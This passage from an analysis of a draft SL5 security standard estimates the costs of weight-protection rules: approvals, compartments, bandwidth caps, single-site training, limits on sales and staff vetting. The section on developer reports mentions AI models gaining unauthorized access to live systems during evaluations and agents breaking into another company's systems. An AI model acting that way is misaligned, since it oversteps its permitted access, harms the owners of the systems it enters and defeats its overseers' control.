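Part of the disagreement may be about what access means. A researcher who can start an approved training program and read its summary uses the weights without being able to copy them. A few dozen people might be enough if the small group contains only those who can copy the weights or change the system that protects them, but that limit would stop most of the company's work if it also covered everyone who uses the model for research. The constrained interfaces that RAND recommends would ease this conflict, but they take time to develop.

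The minimum size of the group also depends on how many requests it has to handle. Suppose 300 researchers each start two enclave experiments a week, and every start needs 15 minutes of a custodian's attention:

600 × 0.25 = 150 hours a week

Twenty custodians who work 40 hours each have 800 hours, so approvals take up almost a fifth of their time. If AI agents raise the number of experiments tenfold, approvals take 1,500 hours, nearly twice what the group has. The developer then has to add custodians, approve experiments in batches, or accept a queue. Custodians who approve hundreds of requests a week may also stop reading them carefully, in which case the approvals delay research but add little security.

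It's hard to tell which burdensome rules a developer could safely drop. RAND found more agreement about which measures belong in each benchmark than about which of them contribute most to security. Its panel also knew more about security than about research. Of the 32 interviewees, 22 specialized in security or insider threats, and the other ten were independent AI experts or senior staff in other roles at AI companies.

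The imbalance was greater in the later study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, where only one of the 20 workshop participants counted AI research among their areas of expertise. Security specialists are better placed to judge what a control prevents than how much it slows experiments.

### Separate compartments for ideas

Know-how leaks through conversations and glimpsed screens as well as files, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalization, which means dividing people, documents and computers into groups that don't share information.

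Each level of the scale divides sensitive work more strictly. At level 2, teams informally share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with codewords, lists of authorized people and separate confidentiality agreements. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so one planted employee can reach only one of them. At level 5, nobody may belong to two of the top compartments, all the work happens at approved secure sites, and some staff may have to live there. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out the ban on belonging to two compartments as especially hard for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

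A group of 100 researchers who can all talk to each other has 4,950 possible pairs. Dividing them into five sealed compartments of 20 leaves 950, or 19 percent. The real loss would be smaller, since managers would put people who need each other in the same compartment, but they can't predict every useful conversation.

Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US government programs "would incur prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She gave no number, and this is one person's judgment, although she had worked closely with the companies. Participants in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues disagreed mainly about whether strict measures were worth the burden. Those who wanted the measures mostly accepted that the burden was heavy, and those who stressed the burden mostly accepted the security need.

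A developer can protect its weights more strictly than its ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and stays at level 2 for its ideas. Its researchers could keep talking freely. A spy among them could learn how to train a similar model but would still have to pay for the training.

### Measured evidence from other fields

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of research under heavy secrecy. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what their job required. At the Los Alamos laboratory, Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to let the scientists discuss their work openly inside the fence. The staff lived on the site, an arrangement that Thiergart thinks today's AI engineers would refuse. The openness also weakened security, as the physicist Klaus Fuchs attended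 the discussions and passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

In his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, Richard Feynman described taking over a group of soldiers who ran calculations on punch-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them the purpose, they solved nine in three months, a ninefold increase in speed. But the group had also changed its leader and methods, and Feynman told the story some thirty years later, so the increase can't all be attributed to lifting the secrecy.

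Biology has better numbers. After the anthrax letters of 2001, US law imposed registration, background checks and access restrictions on laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens. In 2010, Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared research funding with published papers on anthrax and Ebola, and estimated that each US paper cost about two to five times as much after the new rules. The rules may account for only part of the increase, because funding also grew enormously and some of it probably paid for new buildings or less productive projects. The total number of papers still rose, so more money can evidently keep a restricted field growing even if each result costs more.

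*Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, used surveys of software professionals to compare ways of approving code changes. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board delivered changes more slowly, and their changes failed just as often as other teams'. The book recommends review by a teammate combined with automated tests. The results are correlations in self-reported data, and they concern accidental failures. An outside approver who is no better at finding bugs may still deter an engineer who has been bribed. Even so, the findings suggest that AI developers may lose much less time if a second approval comes from a close colleague rather than a distant committee.

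### What developers have reported

OpenAI tightened its internal security in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes a practice called "information tenting", in which employees can work only on projects they have clearance for. Only cleared employees could discuss the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, during its development. The company also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection.

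According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, OpenAI's tighter security rules frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) quotes an insider who complained that "you either had everything or nothing". OpenAI later eased the restrictions. Both articles rely on a single *Financial Times* story with unnamed sources, so they count as one piece of evidence, and it includes no measurement of the slowdown. Still, the easing suggests that the first version of the rules cut off people who needed information, and that OpenAI could fix some of this without giving up the system.

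Anthropic's security changes in 2026 are less direct evidence, because they were mainly meant to contain AI agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations, and another in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the company has since blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic has also reduced standing access to the weights, which is permission people hold permanently instead of requesting it for each task. An SL5 developer would need both measures, but Anthropic has not published their effect on research speed.

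During a companywide security push, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. If they stayed for three months, the company gave up about 38 engineer-years of product development. Because they were product engineers, the immediate delay was probably to features more than to research.

Some of the 2026 measures stopped research outright. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A complete two-week halt would reduce a year's research by 4 percent, far less than the 17 percent reduction from permanent controls at p = 0.2 and k = 2. However, managers may notice a pause more than a small delay in every experiment.

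Developers can lower k by practicing. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* recommends giving engineers an early version of a secure way to access the weights and letting them complain about the friction. The engineers then go back to their old tools while the security team improves the new one. If the lab waits until security is urgent, engineers will have to use whatever the team can build in a hurry, which will disrupt their work much more. A developer that wants to be able to switch on SL5 within six months could have one research team work under the full rules for a few weeks and measure how long its experiments take.

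## Can a protected model still be trained across sites and sold to customers?

Many developers train one model in several data centers at once, and most of them sell access to it over the internet. Both activities need a steady flow of data out of the place that holds the weights. The draft SL5 standard aims to keep that flow very small, so it restricts multi-site training and sales as well as experiments.

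### Three rules for moving weights

Thiergart and colleagues allow a developer to set up weight enclaves at several facilities, but each enclave must stay within one facility and have no direct network link to the others. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. Anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive carried by courier.

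The limit should hold even if an attacker has beaten every other defense unnoticed, because the hardware can't send data any faster. The approach depends on the weights being much larger than anything the enclave has to send out. If that stops being true, the developer needs other controls.

The draft gives no number for the limit. It tells developers to base one on the size of the model and the attackers they expect, and lists the threshold as an open question. In 2024, RAND suggested that for SL4 all outgoing connections together carry no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, though it wanted more research on the figure. For SL5, it allowed no more than 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network by any route, on media that can hold at most a hundredth of the weights.

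A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. Sending a 10-terabyte checkpoint from one site to another over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take 800 seconds (80 trillion bits ÷ 100 billion bits per second).

| Speed out of the enclave | Time to move 10 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 93 days |
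| 50 gigabytes per month (RAND's SL5 limit) | 17 years |

A thief needs much less data than a full checkpoint, which also holds running statistics used in training. A 10-terabyte checkpoint might belong to a model with 1 trillion weights, at 10 bytes per weight. RAND tells developers to assume that a thief will copy only 4 bits of each weight, since models compressed this way still perform decently. That comes to half a terabyte, which would take 4.6 days to copy at 10 megabits per second, while the developer's own 10-terabyte transfer would take three months. RAND recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are when setting a bandwidth limit.

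Couriers are far faster than a capped link. If copying the data, flying it to the other site and loading it there take 12 hours, the average transfer rate is 1.9 gigabits per second. At an assumed $20,000 a trip, weekly deliveries cost about $1 million a year, which is very little for a frontier developer. The main drawback is the risk of flying a complete copy of the model, protected only by encryption and the couriers.

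RAND's rules don't allow such a trip, because any ordinary drive that leaves the isolated network must be too small to hold the weights. The one exception is the tamper-resistant device described earlier. RAND knew of nobody who had built one, so a developer that followed the rules exactly could not yet move a model out of the isolated network where it was trained.

### Training in several places at once

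Developers spread training over several sites because a single site may not have enough power or chips. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes training across multiple data centers, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 this way. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a dedicated fiber network that connects its new data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta so both can work on the same training run.

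In the usual method, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, a site has a gradient, a list of small corrections with one entry per weight, and the sites average their gradients before going on. For a model with 1 trillion weights, at 2 bytes per correction, each site sends out 2 terabytes per step. If the exchange has to finish in 5 seconds, the link must carry:

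16 trillion bits ÷ 5 seconds = 3.2 terabits per second

At 10 megabits per second, a single exchange would take more than 18 days.

Raising the cap a little wouldn't make multi-site training practical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a paper on how countries could check each other's compliance with limits on AI, considers a network so slow that exchanging gradients takes 10 hours. That delay may deter a developer from distributed training, but it wouldn't protect the weights if a thief could copy them in the same 10 hours. Any cap low enough to protect the weights is therefore far too low for ordinary multi-site training. The paper warns that limits meant to prevent distributed training and limits meant to prevent theft would both become less effective if people found ways to compress gradients or weights a lot.

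Sites can also exchange their results less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps and then shares the total change to its weights. In 2024 Prime Intellect, a decentralized training company, used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines in several countries. That model had a hundredth as many weights as the one in this example.

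Thiergart and colleagues go further and suggest that sites exchange gradients once a day by courier, an idea they call speculative. Their example is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. It suits slow exchanges better than other kinds of training because much of the computing time goes into generating the attempts, which each site can do alone.

If each step takes 30 seconds, a day contains 2,880 steps, nearly six times the 500 that DiLoCo's developers typically used between exchanges. If both sites stop for the 12 hours the couriers take, they work for only 24 hours out of every 36 and lose a third of their computing time. If they keep training, each correction is half a day out of date when it arrives. No developer has publicly shown that either approach works for a frontier model. RAND's stricter limit would rule out the plan either way, because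 2 terabytes a day is 1,200 times the monthly allowance.

For now, a developer that adopts the draft should expect to train each protected model at a single site. Suppose it has 1 gigawatt of computing capacity, with 600 megawatts at one site and 400 at another. A run that would take 90 days with both sites takes:

90 ÷ 0.6 = 150 days

The smaller site can still run experiments on less sensitive models or host a second enclave with a copy of the finished model for internal use. But the most important training run takes two months longer.

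A developer can avoid the delay by building one large campus instead of two smaller ones, if it can find a place with enough power. That decision comes years before the campus opens, so it belongs with the long-lead items, even though writing the rule costs nothing. Thiergart and colleagues are asking for other ways to train across sites in case long-distance links can't be made secure enough.

### No customers on an SL5 network

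Under the draft, a company can't sell a protected model directly, because the SL5 network is air-gapped and the public can't reach any part of it. In 2025, Thiergart had listed whether inference could continue at all at SL5 as an open research problem. The draft does let employees and the company's own AI agents keep using the model.

RAND was more open to sales, because the copies that serve customers would stay inside the tamper-resistant devices it described. It wanted more research before anyone tried this, and many details were unsettled. For instance, a developer with a growing service needs to load the model onto more devices quickly, but each way of copying the weights between devices gives thieves another way to steal them.

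Some of this work has begun. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, published with the security firm Irregular, sets out principles for a service that protects both the customer's data and the model. The service could use security features built into the AI chip, or it could connect the chip to a protected area on the server's ordinary processor. Irregular presents the paper as a more detailed version of RAND's advice to use confidential computing at SL4 and SL5. Such a service should make models on sale harder to steal, but the second approach shares Blackwell's weakness of relying on the host processor.

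### Is the model worth more inside the company?

Thiergart and colleagues respond to the loss of sales by arguing that, once a developer is close to automating AI research, its best model will be worth more inside the company than on the market. Such a developer could stop selling its best model and still gain more than it lost.

Current figures don't support this argument yet. Leading developers earn tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly by selling access to their models, and as of August 2026 Anthropic didn't think AI had doubled the speed of its research. Developers' computing budgets offer some evidence for the argument. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which only about $2 billion went to serving users. This split shows that OpenAI valued research highly, but investors paid for much of the rest because they expected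 future products to sell, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could do without customers.

The argument also treats internal use and sales as alternatives, although a developer can normally do both. What it gains by giving up sales is mainly a lower risk of theft. Suppose a developer sells $40 billion a year, 60 percent of it from its best model, and half of those sales would move to an older model if the best one were unavailable. (These figures are invented.) Keeping the best model in-house then costs:

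$40 billion × 0.6 × 0.5 = $12 billion a year

If isolation cuts the yearly chance of theft from 30 percent to 10 percent, it's worth the lost sales when a theft would cost more than:

$12 billion ÷ 0.2 = $60 billion

A company that expects its next model to automate research might well put the loss higher than that, though one that sells a good coding assistant probably wouldn't. If a thief used the model to build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so a developer that counts only its own losses would keep selling it for too long.

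A developer may have to choose between selling its model and using it for research, because a chip that is answering customers can't do research at the same time. If AI researchers produced more value per chip than customers paid for, the developer would have a commercial reason to cut sales even without a security rule. Outsiders might notice, because the company would turn away paying customers or raise prices sharply. Either would be better evidence for the Task Force's argument than any forecast.

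### Selling with weaker protection, through a cap, or later

The simplest compromise is to protect models on sale at a lower level, which developers already do. In May 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called ASL-3, whose security measures are meant to protect the weights from non-state attackers. They include limits on outgoing traffic, which Anthropic expected to tighten over time until it would be very hard to steal the weights undetected. Setting the limits also helped the company understand what data was leaving its systems and why.

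This option loses no sales, but a leading state might still steal the model on sale. That may be acceptable if it is much less dangerous than the model in the enclave. If they are the same model, the enclave achieves little, since a thief will target the less protected copy. RAND gives less secure copies as an example of how weights can be stolen from an otherwise well-protected system.

A second option is a protected site that serves customers but caps its output. Suppose the developer wants the theft of half a terabyte to take two years:

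500 billion bytes ÷ 63 million seconds ≈ 8 kilobytes per second

At 4 bytes per token, that is 2,000 tokens a second, or 40 conversations at 50 tokens a second each. Better compression would allow many more. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a language model tuned to the topic to compress chatbot text to about 9 percent of its size without losing any information. At that rate a token takes about 1.5 bits, and the site could support roughly 850 conversations.

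Even so, this is far too little for a mass market. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its developer service processed 6 billion tokens a minute. If a tenth of those were output, the service sent out 10 million tokens a second, about 240 times what the capped site could carry. Opening 240 such sites wouldn't solve the problem, because a thief who broke into several could take a different part of the weights from each.

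Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to send out even less data. The strongest model would only answer yes-or-no questions. A weaker model outside the protected site would draft a reply, ask the strong model ten questions about it and then revise the draft. Each reply would use 10 bits of the strong model's output, so 8 kilobytes per second would cover more than 6,000 replies a second.

They tested this with two of Anthropic's models, Haiku and the larger Opus, on problems that Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't. With ten answers from Opus, Haiku solved 23 to 72 percent of these problems on the easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones, but it did almost as well when it answered its own questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, it solved 7.9 percent with Opus's help and 6.5 percent without it. Haiku seems to have gained more from checking its own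 work than from Opus's answers.

Opus could also see the correct solution while it answered, which wouldn't be possible with a real customer's problem. Better questions might improve the results, since Haiku's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose to 13.1 percent when Opus wrote the questions. Rinberg and colleagues didn't test open-ended work such as writing or giving advice. On this evidence, customers would get only a small part of the stronger model's advantage.

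A capped site would suit customers who want short, valuable answers, such as a drug company asking which of its compounds to test next. It would work poorly for video generation or long coding sessions. The developer might also have to stop selling the model through ordinary cloud services, because RAND suspected that these services couldn't provide the isolation it wanted even at SL4.

The last option is to use a new model internally at first and sell it later under weaker protection. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for about seven months of testing and preparation, between finishing its training in August 2022 and releasing it in March 2023. A delay does more commercial harm when competitors are close, because customers who leave during the wait may not come back. Holding a model back helps more against a rival catching up than against someone building a weapon, the two dangers Nevo distinguished.

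The table applies each option to the hypothetical developer with $40 billion in sales. It assumes the capped site can meet a tenth of demand for the best model, and that each model is the company's best for 12 months.

| Option | Calculation | Sales lost per year | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | $24bn × 0.5 | $12.0 billion | Theft despite SL5 |
| Capped site | $24bn × 0.9 × 0.5 | $10.8 billion | Attacks through the site's outside connection |
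| Six-month delay | $24bn × 0.5 × 0.5 | $6.0 billion | Theft by a leading state after release |
| Lower level from the start | None | $0 | Theft by a leading state at any time |

On these numbers, the capped site recovers only a tenth of the lost sales, before counting the cost of building it. It makes sense mainly if a few customers will pay much more than the usual price. A six-month delay recovers half of them, but only if customers wait.

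A developer's contracts can prevent it from taking the option it prefers. If it has promised a business customer access to its best model for three years, it would break the agreement by withdrawing that model within the six months the Task Force allows for activating SL5. A clause letting the developer switch the customer to an older model for security reasons would cost little to add now but could be very expensive to negotiate later.

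## What does intelligence-grade vetting cost in time and talent?

The US government takes about eight months on average to decide whether a contractor's employee may see Top Secret information, longer than the six months the Task Force allows for activating SL5. The government considers only US citizens, while a company can include foreigners and vet its own people faster, but the company can check fewer records and must obey more laws.

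### From sponsor to clearance

Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own. According to RAND's guide to the process, a person must need classified information for official duties and have a US agency as sponsor. The employer must also hold a facility clearance, for which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) examines the company and any foreign influence over it. DCSA aims to finish this review within 14 days in 90 percent of cases. For an AI developer, the harder condition to meet is having classified work.

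The employee then fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which covers about ten years of addresses and jobs, along with relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against records and interview the applicant, former colleagues and neighbors. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph. An adjudicator then weighs the file against 13 guidelines and must resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

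Clearance holders then go into continuous vetting, mainly automated checks of criminal, financial and other records. This has largely replaced the reinvestigation they used to go through every five years.

A 1995 executive order limits clearances to US citizens, so a permanent resident who has worked at a US lab for four years can't get one. Agencies can give a non-citizen with rare skills limited access, but never to Top Secret material. Dual citizens can qualify for a clearance, although an adjudicator will look at their foreign ties.

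The fee for an investigation is small compared with the cost of waiting for a clearance. In the early 2020s, DCSA charged agencies a little over $5,000 for a Top Secret investigation and a few hundred dollars for a Secret one, and the government pays for investigations of contractors' employees. If a researcher costs $1 million a year and does nothing useful for 243 days, the company loses about $666,000, more than a hundred times the Top Secret fee. The real loss is lower, because a sensible company would give the researcher less sensitive work in the meantime.

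### Why the official times differ

The 243 days come from DCSA's newest figures for contractors, published by ClearanceJobs, a job site for people with clearances. Initiation takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. Older figures are lower, partly because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gives contractor times on that basis. *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform, gives times for the whole government on the same basis.

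| Who and which cases | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, all cases, newest figures | 243 days | 197 days |
| Contractors, fastest 90%, October to December 2025 | 227 days | 156 days |
| Whole government, fastest 90%, October to December 2025 | 205 days | 92 days |

The government-wide averages include many military recruits (ClearanceJobs, *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process*, 2026), so the contractor figures are a better guide for an AI developer.

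The slowest cases matter most to a developer. In the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), the fastest 90 percent of high-risk investigations, a group that includes Top Secret, took 60 days. If the same group averaged 97 days with every case included, the slowest tenth would average:

(97 − 0.9 × 60) ÷ 0.1 = 430 days

The two figures describe different populations, so 430 is only a rough indication. But investigators have more to check when someone has family, property or earlier jobs abroad, and AI companies employ a lot of people like that.

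GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found significant reliability problems in the clearance statistics that Congress uses for oversight. Two months later, a GAO official told a House hearing that a Top Secret clearance takes over 200 days, 80 percent longer than the government's goal (IANS, *US security clearances stuck in limbo*).

DCSA hopes AI will speed up vetting. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 officials described software that makes many small decisions and passes them to a human. Average times for contractors haven't yet fallen that much. DCSA's backlog has also swung widely, from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the spring quarter, so nobody can promise a developer a particular wait in 2028. The AI industry would add little to the queue. Five developers that each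 submitted 1,000 people would add 5,000 cases, about 3 percent of the backlog.

Agencies avoid much of the delay by letting people start early. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of workers can begin after a preliminary check, though only about half of agencies had recently supplied data. The draft SL5 standard also allows provisional access, with extra safeguards. That seems reasonable for people who write documentation, but if it covers people who can copy weights, a spy would have several months of access before vetting is finished.

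### A private version with five levels

Thiergart and colleagues replace clearances with five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. The company assigns each job a level based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure, and reviews that level every year. Federal regulations divide national security positions into three levels (eCFR, *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*).

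| Level | Vetting | Rules the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | "Private SF-86" | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | "Private SF-86" | Also reports foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the employee and references | Also reports travel; accepts dual authorization |
| SenL-5 | Same interviews, with the most intensive monitoring afterwards | Also follows custodian rules; restrictions after leaving |

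The private SF-86 is a disclosure form modeled on the government's. The company checks it only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use, which exclude the government's intelligence files. It rescreens staff every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, the latter more than four times as often as under the government's old five-year cycle.

The rescreening workload is manageable. A developer with 1,000 people at SenL-5 would rescreen about 923 of them a year (1,000 × 12 ÷ 13). If each case takes 40 hours, the work would take about 37,000 hours a year and need roughly 20 full-time investigators. At an assumed $150 an hour, it would cost about $5.5 million a year, a small expense for a frontier developer.

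Vetting files also create a security risk. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish describes the SF-86 as containing everything someone would need for blackmail, and recalls that Chinese state hackers stole 22 million such records from the US government. A developer that collected similar information from every employee would hold a smaller version of that database, and a spy looking for recruits would want it almost as much as the weights. The developer would need strong protection for it from the first day, before its secure network is finished.

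Thiergart and colleagues call the framework the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance program but leave open whether it is enough. Government vetting may not be enough either. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began spying for Moscow in 1985, held a Top Secret clearance and passed two polygraph tests before his arrest in 1994.

### What an employer may not check or ask

US law gives the government national security exceptions that private companies mostly don't get, so the government's vetting methods would conflict with several laws if a developer copied them.

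The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can't ask about disabilities, including many mental health conditions, before it makes a job offer. It can ask between the offer and the first day of work, provided it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. After that, medical questions must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. This last rule causes the most difficulty for SL5, because most of the people a developer would need to vet already work there.

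Private employers also can't search the FBI's criminal files unless a law authorizes it, and they have no access to intelligence databases. They usually buy reports from background-check firms instead. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer needs the person's written permission to get a report. Before rejecting someone because of it, the employer must give them a copy and time to dispute it. A federal agency can postpone that notice when it would endanger an investigation, but a company can't, and may have to show a suspected spy what it has found.

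Federal law keeps old arrests and debts out of some background reports, but not for jobs that pay $75,000 or more, so the limit would rarely protect an AI researcher. California, where several frontier developers are based, is stricter. Its law generally keeps convictions more than seven years old out of background reports at any salary, unless a regulator requires the check. Employers there also may not ask applicants about past cannabis use, except for jobs that need a federal background check or clearance. They may obtain credit reports only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets, which should cover the custodians of weights.

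Discrimination law is the largest obstacle to copying the citizenship rule. An employer generally can't prefer citizens over refugees, people with asylum or most recent permanent residents unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. This protection doesn't cover people on temporary work visas, so a developer could refuse to hire someone as a custodian because they hold an H-1B visa, but a citizens-only policy would be risky. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs, but it dropped the case in 2025.

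Civil rights law also bans discrimination by national origin, including against visa holders. A company may ask everyone about foreign contacts, but it can't give tougher interviews only to people born in China, even if Chinese intelligence is its main concern. The law exempts jobs covered by a government security program, but a private standard such as the SL5 draft doesn't count as one.

Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure how much monitoring is feasible under California's privacy laws or under Illinois's biometric privacy law, which lets people sue over fingerprints or face scans collected without written consent. California doesn't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so restrictions on departing SenL-5 staff would have to rely on confidentiality, and a custodian could join a rival immediately after leaving.

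### The people a citizenship rule would exclude

No frontier developer publishes the share of its researchers who are not US citizens, so the best evidence is indirect. In 2019 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported that more than half of the US AI workforce and about two thirds of graduate students in related fields were born abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those in the top fifth who worked at US institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States.

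That leaves 63 percent who started their studies abroad. Some have since become citizens, and the sample includes universities. If a third of that group are now US citizens, about 42 percent of the whole sample are non-citizens. A developer with 1,000 researchers in the same proportions couldn't get clearances for about 420 of them.

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart called US clearance processes "too slow to be workable for the AI industry". She also thought many non-citizen technical staff might hold critical positions and couldn't be replaced. Her assessment is informal, but both points fit the data. She wanted developers to treat anyone who wants to work on the American side and can pass some new kind of screening as an asset. The draft she later co-wrote doesn't settle how to screen foreigners. A US company can't easily confirm what someone did in Shanghai or Moscow ten years ago. Calling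 a former employer there may alert the intelligence service the company is worried about.

Researchers who dislike the vetting process, which can require listing every foreign friend on a form, can leave for another employer, whether or not they are citizens. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

The evidence on whether restrictions drive people away is mixed. In a paper published in 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities after the Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to charges against several academics. Of those surveyed, 72 percent said they didn't feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, although 89 percent still wanted to contribute to US leadership in science. However,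 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

Neither study measures the effect of a background check. Prosecution is much more frightening than a background check, so the first study probably overstates the reaction to vetting. The second covers people who mostly worked without strict vetting, so it may understate the reaction. From the two together, I think a developer loses few people by asking questions and many by requiring citizenship, which by definition excludes non-citizens.

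Vetting also turns away honest people by mistake. Suppose a developer screens 1,000 employees, 2 of whom work for a foreign service, and the process catches half of the spies but wrongly rejects 5 percent of everyone else. It removes 1 spy and about 50 loyal employees. That may be a good trade if the spy could have copied the weights, but it is a bad one for jobs with no access to anything sensitive.

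### Two people at all hours

If the draft's two-person rule for Red Zones applies around the clock, one post takes:

2 × 24 × 7 = 336 hours a week

336 ÷ 40 = 8.4 full-time staff

Vacation, illness and training might take 15 percent of everyone's time, which leaves 34 working hours a week. If shifts also overlap by half an hour three times a day, so that people can hand over properly, the post needs another 21 hours:

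(336 + 21) ÷ 34 = 10.5 full-time staff

A large site with 20 server halls, each a separate Red Zone, would need 210 people just to keep two in every hall. At $250,000 each, they would cost about $53 million a year, roughly a thousandth of the price of the one-gigawatt site. If racks are opened 230 times a day, as guessed earlier, and each repair takes two people half an hour, repairs would take 1,610 staff hours a week and require about 47 more people.

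Finding that many trustworthy people is harder than paying them. If each of the 210 has a 99.8 percent chance of being loyal, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one isn't (1 − 0.998²¹⁰). The two-person rule helps because a disloyal employee has an honest partner watching. The chance that the group contains at least two disloyal people is about 7 percent, and those two would have to work the same shift. These figures assume that people turn independently, but a foreign service that had recruited one guard would probably ask about the guard's colleagues.

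A developer could need fewer staff by reading the rule differently. If two people have to be present only when somebody is inside, a locked hall with working alarms needs nobody in it, and the company pays mainly for repairs and for guards outside. The two readings differ by well over a hundred staff per large site, and Thiergart and colleagues could settle which one applies with one sentence in the next version.

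### How many people need the top level?

Defenders of strict vetting can reply that it affects few people, since only the custodians of the weights need SenL-5. If a developer with 1,000 researchers needs 40 custodians, a citizens-only rule for those jobs would still leave it about 580 citizens to choose from, on the estimate above. The government could clear 40 people without much trouble, and the other researchers could keep working under lighter checks.

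The draft undermines this reply by treating offices on the SL5 network as Red Zones, which require SenL-5 for unescorted entry. SenL-5 would then include nearly every researcher who uses the network regularly, plus the guards and technicians. The developer in this example would have more than 1,200 people at that level instead of about 300.

| Who must hold SenL-5 | People | Non-citizen researchers affected if the level required a clearance |
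|---|---|---|
| Custodians, hall staff and repair staff | 40 + 210 + 47 = 297 | Those among the 40 custodians, whom citizens could replace |
| All of these plus the other 960 researchers | 1,257 | About 420 |

A developer could therefore avoid most of the talent cost by allowing SenL-3 or SenL-4 staff into offices that hold no weights. This would raise the risk that someone photographs research results, but that matters less if the developer is mainly trying to protect the weights.

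### Borrowing from nuclear power

Nevo proposes that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, work with DCSA on a screening process for AI staff that "balance[s] security needs with hiring efficiency". The process would fall between a clearance and a private check. He accepts that it may need exceptions to employment law, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

Nuclear plants are a close match in some ways, because private companies own most of them and run the vetting themselves. Before employees may enter the protected parts of a plant alone, the operator verifies their identity, work history and credit, interviews references, and arranges a psychological assessment. A federal law lets the operator send fingerprints to the FBI. Staff also face random drug tests, and supervisors watch for changes in behavior. Foreigners can qualify, but the operator must verify their immigration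 status.

A similar rule for AI would solve several of the legal problems above. Companies would get FBI checks, though not intelligence files, and the federal requirement would give them a much better defense if someone sued over a vetting question. Nuclear vetting also aims mainly to keep out unstable or malicious people who might damage a reactor, while a patient foreign intelligence service will pick someone with a clean record and a calm temperament. RAND has studied seven US security regimes, including nuclear power, as possible models for AI labs.

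The two vetting rules for nuclear plant workers took very different amounts of time. Congress ordered FBI fingerprint checks in 1986, and the commission had a rule the following year. The commission proposed the broader access rule in 1984 but did not finalize it until 1991. If an AI rule took seven years from now, it would arrive in 2033, well after the Task Force's deadline, so fingerprint checks are worth requesting first.

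CISA may also be short of staff to design such a program. In September 2026, its acting director said about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearances (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

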